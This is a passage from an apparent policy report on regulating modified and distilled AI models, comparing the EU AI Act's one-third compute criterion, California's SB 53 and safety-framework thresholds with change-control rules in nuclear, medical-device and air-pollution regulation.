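OpenAI's "High" level requires safeguards before release, and its "Critical" level requires them during development too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an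 agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI decided that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The classification had been uncertain for 25 days, and the precaution turned out to be correct. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result before tightening security, people inside the company would have worked with a "Critical" model under weaker controls for most of that time.

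A rule-maker can combine the useful parts of these frameworks by requiring a retest by a set date or after any of several listed events, whichever comes first. Suitable events include further training, a large increase in the inference budget, new tools, access to fine-tuning, publication of the weights, and the appearance of a public scaffold that clearly outperforms the one used in the last test. The date covers gains that nobody noticed. Testing more often also allows a smaller g, so the developer can justify a narrower margin.

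### The objection that wide margins catch harmless models

Critics of wide margins can cite the companies' own documents. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be unable, for a substantial period, to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. During that period, developers and customers would bear the burden of safeguards against a danger that may not exist. False alarms also take up evaluators' time, a problem that Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes with compute thresholds.

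Cautious assumptions also compound. Testers may assume a skilled attacker, remove all refusals, add a generous forecast of later gains, take the upper end of the error range, and set T below the level at which experts expect harm. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they can place almost any new model over the line, so that the classification no longer helps anyone decide where to concentrate effort.

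A good solution is for testers to use realistic elicitation and their best estimates of g and T, and to express caution only through z. Anyone who thinks the margin is too wide can then dispute that one number and the costs used to set it.

Better testing also narrows the margin. In the example, either quadrupling the number of tasks or testing again after three months would put the model under the line. Developers can therefore contest a cautious classification by producing evidence, which gives them a reason to pay for more testing. This approach works less well for human trials, where quadrupling the number of participants may take months.

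The harm from a false alarm depends on what the classification requires. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 classifiers at a narrow class of information and offered exemptions to vetted users, so most customers probably noticed little. Astra's safeguards were more disruptive, and OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Astra did have the capability, but the same restrictions on a harmless model would be hard to defend for more than a few weeks. This is a reason for any classification based on "cannot rule out" to have an expiry date and to require new tests before renewal.

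These replies are weakest for open models. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its own misuse tests might be impossible to pass for a model with published weights, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. If a model is over the line, a company that sells access through its own servers has to add protections, while a developer that publishes weights may have to withhold the model altogether. A false alarm therefore harms the open developer far more, but a miss also harms the public more, since nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so a wide margin for open models needs its own justification.

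## Deciding when a modified model is a new model, and who answers for it

A test result applies to one version of a model. When someone trains that version further, a regulator has to decide whether the old classification still holds and, if it doesn't, who must assess the new version. European and American lawmakers have answered these questions differently, though both rely mainly on how much compute the change used.

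### The one-third criterion in Europe

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to a recital to the Act, people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for downstream modifiers, the people and companies that change someone else's model.

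Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission added an "indicative criterion" that is easier to apply, namely that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The example model was trained with 8×10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 2.7×10^25 FLOP, which costs about $37 million at the price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute uses 8×10^23 FLOP and costs about $1.1 million. This is far below the criterion, even if the fine-tuning makes the model much better at some dangerous task.

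The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount to treat people who modify small and large models equally. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so by the usual formula for training compute, a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The fraction achieves the equal treatment the Commission wanted, but it measures how much text the modifier used, and a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model's abilities a lot.

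The Commission also argued that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That is a good reason to make those who make large modifications responsible for them, but it doesn't show that the effects of small modifications are foreseeable or harmless.

Few modifications today use a third of the compute, and the Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In principle, the Commission could still treat a company whose fine-tune used 1 percent of the compute as a new provider, because the underlying test is the effect of the change. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. A company that relied on this answer would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later treated it as a provider. The guidelines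 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
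- For any other general-purpose model, the modifier uses a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

The substitute values can be much stricter than the ordinary criterion. Suppose a company adds 5×10^24 FLOP to the example model. If it knows the original model's training compute, it can work out that it has added about 6 percent and is not a provider. If it can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP applies, and the company is a provider. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers, which gives them a strong reason to estimate it.

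An estimate can also be disputed, because the Commission accepts compute figures accurate to within 30 percent. If the original developer reports 8×10^25, the true figure may be anywhere from 5.6×10^25 to 1.04×10^26, and a third of it from 1.9×10^25 to 3.5×10^25.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. It adds information about its changes to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used for the modification.

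The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. It would be hard to limit a risk assessment to the modification, because a dangerous ability may come from combining the original model's knowledge of biology with the laboratory planning skills that the modifier trained into it.

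Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep the model's documentation accurate if the modifier stays below a third. The implicit answer seems to be the original provider, even though it didn't make the change and may not know about it. If nobody updates the documentation, customers may rely on an outdated description of the model's biases and risks.

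These rules did not change in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modified general-purpose models in the July amendments, and the European Commission still gives the one-third criterion and the same substitute values in its online answers about the Act. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

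A separate rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. (A system is a model plus an interface and other components.) Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must, where relevant, tell them about known limitations and ways the system can fail, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act.

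This test has no compute threshold, so new tools or instructions can be enough to meet it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies may adjust a model's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that the change was not substantial even if the effect is the same. The rule for high-risk systems also depends on how a company intends people to use its product, so a general programming assistant that becomes very good at breaking into networks would not normally be covered.

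### When the original developer makes the change

The one-third criterion applies only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. If the provider trains its model further, or hires someone to do so, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the training uses. It interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version made the distinction between the provider's changes and other people's explicit.

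Developers constantly make small changes to their models, and sometimes sell a heavily retrained version under a new name. The Commission found it too hard to say which changes matter enough to create a new model, so it adopted a rule that gives providers legal certainty.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's life, so it can't avoid the duty by describing an update as minor. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but doesn't define that phrase.

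The broad definition can also let a heavily modified model keep a later compliance deadline. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a developer first sold a model in June 2025, improved it greatly with reinforcement learning in 2026, and released the result under a new name, it would legally be the same model, and the 2027 deadline would still apply. The Commission accepts that this can happen, and that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public.

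It's also unclear how a downstream company that substantially modifies such a model now is supposed to fulfil its duties when the original provider may not yet have to supply any documentation. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

### Several modifiers in a row

The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of modifications by different people. Suppose the example model is open. One company trains it further with 2.6×10^25 FLOP and publishes the result. A second company does the same to that version, and a third to the second company's version. Each has used less than a third of the original model's compute, so none meets the criterion. Yet the final model has had 1.58×10^26 FLOP of training, almost twice the original amount.

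The allowance is even larger if each company compares its work with the version it received. Total compute can then grow by up to a third at every step, reaching about 2.4 times the original amount after three steps and about 10 times after eight. The guidelines refer only to "the original model", which could mean either the first model or the version each company received.

A series of $36 million modifications is unlikely for now. Much more often, dozens of people make cheap changes to an open model, building on each other's work. Adding up their compute would achieve little, because the total might still be only 2 or 3 percent of the original model's. A better rule would compare the current version's test results with those of the last version that somebody properly assessed. Under that rule, though, whoever made the latest small change would have to answer for a difference that mostly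 came from others.

A similar gap exists at the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train. If its developer adds 1.5×10^24, the total passes 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If another company adds the same amount, the addition is only 17 percent of the original compute, so that company isn't a provider under the criterion. The original developer's version is still below 10^25, so it is unclear whether anyone must report the modified model, even though it has passed the threshold.

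Someone can also merge two models by combining their weights, which takes almost no computation. The guidelines require a provider to count the compute used to train all the weights it combines. But merging usually works best between models with a common ancestor, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count the ancestor's compute once or twice. If two companies each add 10^24 FLOP to the same 6×10^24 FLOP model and someone merges the results, the total is 8×10^24 FLOP if the ancestor is counted once, which is below the threshold, or 1.4×10^25 FLOP if it is counted twice, which is above it.

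### Cumulative counting in California

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total compute used for pre-training and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whatever share a modification contributes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The example model therefore becomes a frontier model once its developer adds more than a quarter of the original compute.

The law is harder to apply when a different company does the fine-tuning. The compute count includes the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count all the compute already used on it, or that each company counts only its own. Curl (2025) thinks the text favours the first reading, but shows in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that both readings have awkward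 results.

Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively. Suppose a Qwen model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train, and Airbnb used another 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it to answer customers' questions. If the original compute counts toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb has trained a frontier model. Because its revenue is well above $500 million, it would then have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

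If Airbnb counts only its own compute, it has no such duties. But under that rule, a company like Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, could take the same open model, add 5×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and sell one of the world's most capable programming models without qualifying as a frontier developer.

The compute a modified model inherits from its base model is also hard to trace. Alibaba had not disclosed how much it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor California could be sure whether a fine-tuned version was over the threshold. SB 53 gives no default figure to use when the base model's compute is unknown.

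Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would include Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology could make the change, but the department can only recommend changes. The state's November proposal on research spending wouldn't solve the problem either, because it adds companies to the "large" category without removing any that qualify through revenue.

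Legislators could also keep inheritance but exempt a modifier whose own training used less than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. That much compute costs about $1.4 million at the price given earlier. Airbnb, which used 10^22 FLOP, would be exempt, but Cursor, which used 5×10^25 FLOP, would not. Like the EU's criterion, this rule would miss a small fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards.

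The table compares the two laws for the example model. It assumes that everyone knows the original compute.

| Change to a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP | EU, under the one-third criterion | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer adds 1% | Same model; its provider keeps the risk assessment up to date | Not a frontier model |
| Another company adds 1% | No new provider | Not a frontier model |
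| The original developer adds 26% | Same model | Frontier model |
| Another company adds 26% | No new provider | Frontier model only if the company inherits the original compute |
| Another company adds 35% | The company becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties | Frontier model only if the company inherits the original compute |
| Another company adds tools and longer reasoning | No new provider | Not a frontier model |

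The last row describes a common kind of business. Endal and colleagues give the example of Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents. The company connects existing models to documents and databases and links prompts together, without retraining the models. On legal advice, it regards itself as a distributor and leaves the duties for general-purpose models to the original providers.

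California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning more clearly. Until 2027, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning below those thresholds would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing critical harm.

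This left no gap in responsibility between the two companies, but it made the original developer answer for changes it might be unable to prevent. Developers of open models strongly opposed this. The fixed amount would also have become a smaller share of the original model's training compute as models grew. It was 30 percent for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

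### Counting a distilled model

Distillation is harder to count because the smaller model (the student) learns from text generated by the larger one (the teacher) but doesn't contain the teacher's weights.

In the EU, the student's developer must count the compute the teacher used to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Including the generation compute can change the student's classification. Suppose the student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 1 trillion parameters. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing the text takes about 2 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 2×10^25 FLOP. This brings the total to 2.6×10^25, well above the threshold.

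If the developer generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, it would also have to count the compute used to generate the discarded text, and the total would exceed 2×10^26 FLOP. But if the text were already public, only the student model's own 6×10^24 FLOP would count. The Commission made this exception because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. As a result, two identical student models can be classified differently because of where their training data was stored.

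SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. Curl argues that California may need to count it, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and sell only a small distilled version that the law doesn't cover. The large model would still make its developer a frontier developer, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the version customers use. If another company does the distilling, that company may have no duties under the law.

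Counting all of the teacher's compute would go too far in the other direction. A small model that summarises messages on a phone would count as a frontier model if it had learned from a large one. The $5 million minimum in New York's original distillation clause avoided this. At the earlier price, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 FLOP, enough to exclude most small students. Since legislators dropped the clause, New York officials will have the same problem as California's.

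Even a well-written distillation clause would be hard to enforce. The developer of a student model may have bought the teacher's answers through an ordinary account, or collected them from the internet without knowing which model wrote them. Such a clause is therefore most useful against companies that distil their own models, since they have records of what they did.

### A test based on consequences as well as compute

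In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg proposed a hybrid test for whether a modification is substantial. It combines a compute threshold with consequence scanning, in which the people responsible for a product work through its intended and unintended effects. In this test, they check whether the modification creates a new risk or increases an existing one. Hacker is a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), and Holweg is a professor of operations management at Oxford.

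Modifications can be ordered by how deeply they change a model. Prompts and settings change it least, followed by connecting the model to a company's documents, then fine-tuning, and finally distillation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a classification in which system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning are insubstantial changes, while extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking are substantial.

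Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and someone with the weights can often do this with very little compute. Hacker and Holweg class jailbreaking as a substantial modification, so in their scheme a change in risk can evidently be enough to make a modification substantial, however little compute it uses. This is the scheme's main advantage over the one-third criterion. A company that used 1 percent of the original compute to teach the example model to attack networks would become responsible for the result.

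To examine the risks in more detail, they recommend Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method. The modifier lists ways the product could fail, then rates each by how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone would notice it. In one of their examples, an assistant for factory maintenance retrieves an outdated manual and endangers a worker. Retrieval is on their list of insubstantial modifications, so the example also shows why a list of techniques can't replace an assessment of consequences.

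The hybrid test makes the outcome less certain. A company can calculate its compute before it starts, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a change increases risk. The modifier would also usually carry out the scan, and it would take on more duties if it found a substantial change. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of changes that always count, such as removing refusals or training on tasks related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most other small modifiers could then rely on the compute threshold.

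Hacker and Holweg also want the original developer to test the base model with standard benchmarks, and the modifier to test its version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model later produces something harmful, investigators can give the same input to the base model. If the base model behaves properly, the modification probably caused the problem.

This is a sensible way to investigate a wrong answer about car insurance. It works less well for misuse. If a customer can fine-tune away a model's refusals with a few hundred examples, the base model will pass the comparison, but its developer may still have been careless to allow this.

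### Three ways to allocate the duties

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the main options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Legislators can place duties directly on downstream developers, or require the original developer to foresee and reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. Or they can rely on other tools, such as clarifying how liability law applies to modifiers and publishing voluntary guidance.

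Williams and colleagues expected duties on original developers to be necessary, and thought direct duties on modifiers might also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their main worry about direct regulation was that downstream developers are varied and far more numerous than original developers, which makes them hard to supervise and easy to discourage. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that downstream companies increasingly depend on a few providers for models, data and computing infrastructure, and finds no reason to exempt those providers from responsibility for downstream harm.

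How well each option works depends largely on who holds the weights.

### Modification on the original developer's servers

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The customer prepares and uploads its data, the developer runs the training, and the customer pays a fee that typically depends on the amount of data. The customer then pays again each time it uses the fine-tuned model.

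Duties on the original developer suit this arrangement well because the developer can screen the data, test the tuned model before switching it on, watch for misuse and shut the model down. It also earns money from every modification. The Commission's guidelines do not settle which company counts as the modifier here, but suggest that control over the weights may be important. If the original provider is the modifier, each customer's version is part of the same model, and the provider's continuing duties cover all of them.

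A developer with thousands of customers can't run a human trial on every tuned version. It can instead test the service by having its own experts try to produce the most dangerous model they can within the limits it sets for customers. Each customer's version then needs only a quick automatic check. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* supports testing the training procedure as well as the model it produces, because the results for one trained version don't describe the next. For the procedures studied, a full audit took only minutes to hours of compute.

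Direct duties on customers can be light. A customer knows what the product is for and who will use it, so it is the right party to test the model in that setting, describe the intended use and report incidents. It can't inspect the weights or secure them against theft, so requiring it to do either would be pointless.

Liability is also fairly practical here because both companies can be identified and the developer has records of the data and the tuned model. Voluntary guidance may be enough for a harmless customer-service model, but it won't stop a customer who wants the dangerous version.

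### Modification of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who modifies them, inspect the result or withdraw the model. A duty to foresee modifications therefore has to be met before release. The developer can fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and decide whether the worst version it can produce is safe to publish. It can't sensibly promise to monitor every later version, and a law that required this would in effect prohibit open release.

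Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can put proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source licence and still keep the exemptions that the AI Act gives to open models. These restrictions give the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but they have little effect on an anonymous person who downloads the weights to remove the safeguards.

Direct duties matter more for open models because the modifier may be the only one who knows about the change. They work best for companies that sell or publish a modified model under their own name, since a regulator can find them, and badly for individuals and modifiers abroad. Someone can download a model developed in one country, fine-tune it in another and offer the result in a third. The EU's rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on its market, wherever they are based, but regulators still have to find them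 and collect any fine.

Responsibility can shift to another company without any modification. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product sold there, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider, which means it has to document a training process it had no part in.

Liability applies to small modifiers that no regulator supervises, but only after someone has suffered harm. It deters an established company better than a hobbyist who could not pay for the damage. Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also to count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products.

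The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so courts can choose a test based on risk. Borrowing the one-third criterion would make the two laws easier to follow, but a company that made a model dangerous by fine-tuning it with 1 percent of the original training compute would not be its manufacturer. Victims might then have to sue the original developer, which had no control over the change.

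Hosts can follow what happens to open models more easily than the original developers can. Repository operators can see which modified models are popular, and cloud companies may be running them. Yet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers, and whoever uploads a model to a repository remains its provider. Hosts can't test everything they store, but they could require uploaders to name the parent model and the compute they added, and remove a version when a regulator identifies it as dangerous. The database of general-purpose models and their modifications that Hacker and Holweg recommend could use the same information. Then a company that receives the fourth version of a model could at least find out what the previous three modifiers had done.

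Ordinary users have no duties under these rules. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies. This seems right for most use, but it means that someone who connects an open model to powerful tools on a private computer has no model-related duties before causing harm. Duties on providers can reduce this risk only by influencing which weights become public.

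## How other fields regulate changed and easily converted products

A threshold set at a fixed share of compute, such as the EU's one-third criterion, misses small changes that have large effects. American regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices, factories and guns have dealt with similar problems for decades. Some require whoever makes a change to screen it against written criteria. Others classify a product from the start by what it can readily become, so fewer later changes need a new decision.

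### Screening changes at a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence based on a safety analysis report. This describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it can. Operators change their plants all the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't review every new valve. Since 1962 a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 has let operators make many changes without asking first. The current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. In practice, an operator works through five steps:

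1. It establishes through ordinary engineering work that the change is safe. The rule itself decides only whether the NRC has to approve the change.
2. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are part of the licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment.
3. It screens the change, asking whether it could adversely affect a function, procedure or calculation described in the safety report. If not, it can go ahead.
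4. If the change could have such an effect, the operator evaluates it against eight criteria. Meeting any one of them means that it needs an amendment before making the change.
5. If the change meets none of them, the operator makes it, keeps a written evaluation for inspectors, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, explains that the size of an adverse effect doesn't matter in step 3. A change with both good and bad effects needs the full evaluation. Effects can also be indirect. New pump bearings need evaluation if they affect how the pump performs, even if the safety report never mentions bearings, so an operator can't rely only on searching the report for that word.

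Under the eight criteria, an operator needs approval for a change that would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report analyses
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
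- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety report

Operators have to apply each criterion separately. They can't use a reduction in an accident's consequences to offset an increase in its likelihood.

The NRC treats an increase in radiation dose as "minimal" if it is no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit, and the new dose stays within a lower guideline value for that accident. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present criteria, gives examples. In one, an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to a thyroid dose of 50 rem, with a legal limit of 300 and a guideline of 75. Ten percent of the gap is 25 rem, so the operator can make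 a change that raises the dose to 70 without approval. In another, a change would raise the dose from 25 rem to 65. This needs approval because the increase of 40 rem exceeds the allowance of 27.5, even though the final dose is lower than in the first example.

An operator could try to use up the margin through many small changes. The operator compares each change with the plant as already modified, so each can use up to 10 percent of the remaining gap, and seven maximum-size changes would use more than half of the original gap. The guideline value prevents this because once the dose in the example reaches 75 rem, any further increase needs approval, apart from differences of about 0.1 rem that the NRC treats as calculation error.

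### Disputed criteria and a failed self-assessment

Before 1999, operators needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", or if a change reduced the "margin of safety". Read strictly, "may be increased" covered almost any conceivable increase, and the NRC concluded that this had burdened the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The rule didn't define "margin of safety", and people disagreed for years about what it meant. The 1999 revision replaced both phrases. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" for changes that needed approval, because people confused the need for a review with a finding that the change was unsafe.

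Some commenters complained at the time that "minimal" was vague too, and asked for thresholds based on calculated risk. The NRC declined, but in July 2026 it proposed letting operators use risk estimates, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that an increase was minimal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators could also change some calculation methods without approval if they had an approved programme for validating them. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

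The San Onofre plant in California shows what can go wrong when operators judge their own changes. Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators in 2010 and 2011, after concluding from its own evaluation that it needed approval only for some related changes to the technical specifications. NRC inspectors examined the evaluation in 2009 and found no problems. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked, and the company discovered that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other. The leak exposed the public to almost no radiation, but the company closed the plant permanently in June 2013.

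Members of Congress and public interest groups asked why such a large replacement hadn't needed approval. Their question helped prompt the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). NRC staff responded to the inquiry in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The company had switched to a different computer program for one calculation and judged the switch under the wrong part of the rule. According to the Inspector General, the replacement had also changed at least 14 calculation methods in the safety report that were left out of the screening.

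Oversight had also been thin. The company submitted six updates to the plant's safety report in ten years, but NRC staff documented only two reviews of them, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

It is less clear that a formal review would have saved the plant. A former senior NRC official for the region told the Inspector General that the company should have requested an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Dapas and colleagues defended the rule, tracing the wear to a design error nobody had recognised and pointing out that the screening process is not meant to check whether a design works.

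They are right that an operator can't screen for an error it doesn't know about. But an amendment would have required the NRC to write a safety evaluation, notify the public and let people request a hearing, and outside engineers might have noticed what the company missed. However, the former official was speaking in hindsight, and the inspectors who looked at the evaluation in 2009 saw nothing wrong.

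### Changed medical devices, and plans approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on manufacturers to judge their own changes. Many medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under FDA regulations, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. If the manufacturer decides that a change doesn't need clearance, it records its reasons in its own files. Unlike a nuclear operator, which must regularly send its regulator a summary of such decisions, the manufacturer doesn't have to send one to the FDA.

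This makes a wrong decision easy to miss. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope after concluding that the redesign needed no new clearance. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to reach the small intestine. The FDA later disagreed and required an application. While the application was pending, a Los Angeles hospital linked an outbreak of drug-resistant infections to the device, which was very hard to clean. The FDA left the device on the market because it feared a shortage, and cleared a modified version in January 2016. As with San Onofre, it's uncertain whether an earlier review would have found the problem.

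Case-by-case clearance is also slow for software that improves every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the plans as a way to avoid a new submission for each significant modification. The FDA first finalized its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

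Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of such a plan: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on new scans. Its plan would specify the test data, the minimum accuracy for each new version, and checks for drops in accuracy among particular groups of patients.

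The FDA reviews the plan together with the device application. The company can then release a retrained version that passes the agreed tests. If a version fails, or the company wants a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market and includes example scenarios.

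A plan fixes the tests before anyone knows the results, so a manufacturer with a disappointing score can't switch to an easier test. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. We also have little experience to judge plans by, since Congress didn't give the FDA explicit authority to approve them until December 2022.

### Classifying a factory by its potential to emit

US air-pollution law takes account of future changes when it first classifies a factory. Under the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, a factory is a "major" source if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. For certain industries, such as oil refineries and cement plants, the threshold is 100 tons. Where the rule applies, a company needs a permit before building a major source and generally must install the best available pollution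 controls.

"Potential to emit" means the most a factory could emit given its physical and operational design. Suppose a factory subject to the 250-ton threshold emits 60 pounds of a pollutant for every hour it runs. Its owner plans to run it for 3,000 hours a year, which would produce 90 tons. But it could run for all 8,760 hours in a year, so its potential to emit is about 263 tons and it is a major source.

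The owner can avoid this by accepting an enforceable limit. If a permit restricts the factory to 8,000 hours, its potential falls to 240 tons. The owner may never have intended to run it longer than that, so the limit need not change how the factory operates, but the regulator no longer has to rely on the owner's intentions.

Counting every possible hour also reduces the need for later reviews. Running an existing factory for longer does not generally count as a change, unless a permit condition prohibits the longer hours. If the regulator later relaxes a limit that the owner relied on to stay below the threshold, the factory has to meet the requirements for major sources as though it had not yet been built.

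A permit limit may not control what a factory emits if inspectors can't easily verify it. In a case against the timber company Louisiana-Pacific, a federal court held in 1987 that a general cap on tons emitted did not reduce a plant's potential to emit, because it was too hard to verify. Limits on operating hours or on the amount of material burned did count, because inspectors can check them in the records. In 2021 the Inspector General of the Environmental Protection Agency still found permits whose limits did not follow the agency's guidance on making them enforceable in practice.

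People have also disputed who must be able to enforce a limit for it to count. The federal text counts only limits that are "federally enforceable", a condition that a federal appeals court rejected in 1995. The Illinois General Assembly's *Potential to Emit* also counts limits that a state or local agency can enforce legally and in practice.

The federal rule handles a series of small changes less well. A project at an existing major source counts as a major modification only if it causes a significant increase in emissions by itself. An owner can therefore benefit from splitting a large project into several small ones, and regulators then have to argue that the small projects are parts of one larger project.

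### Kits that can become guns

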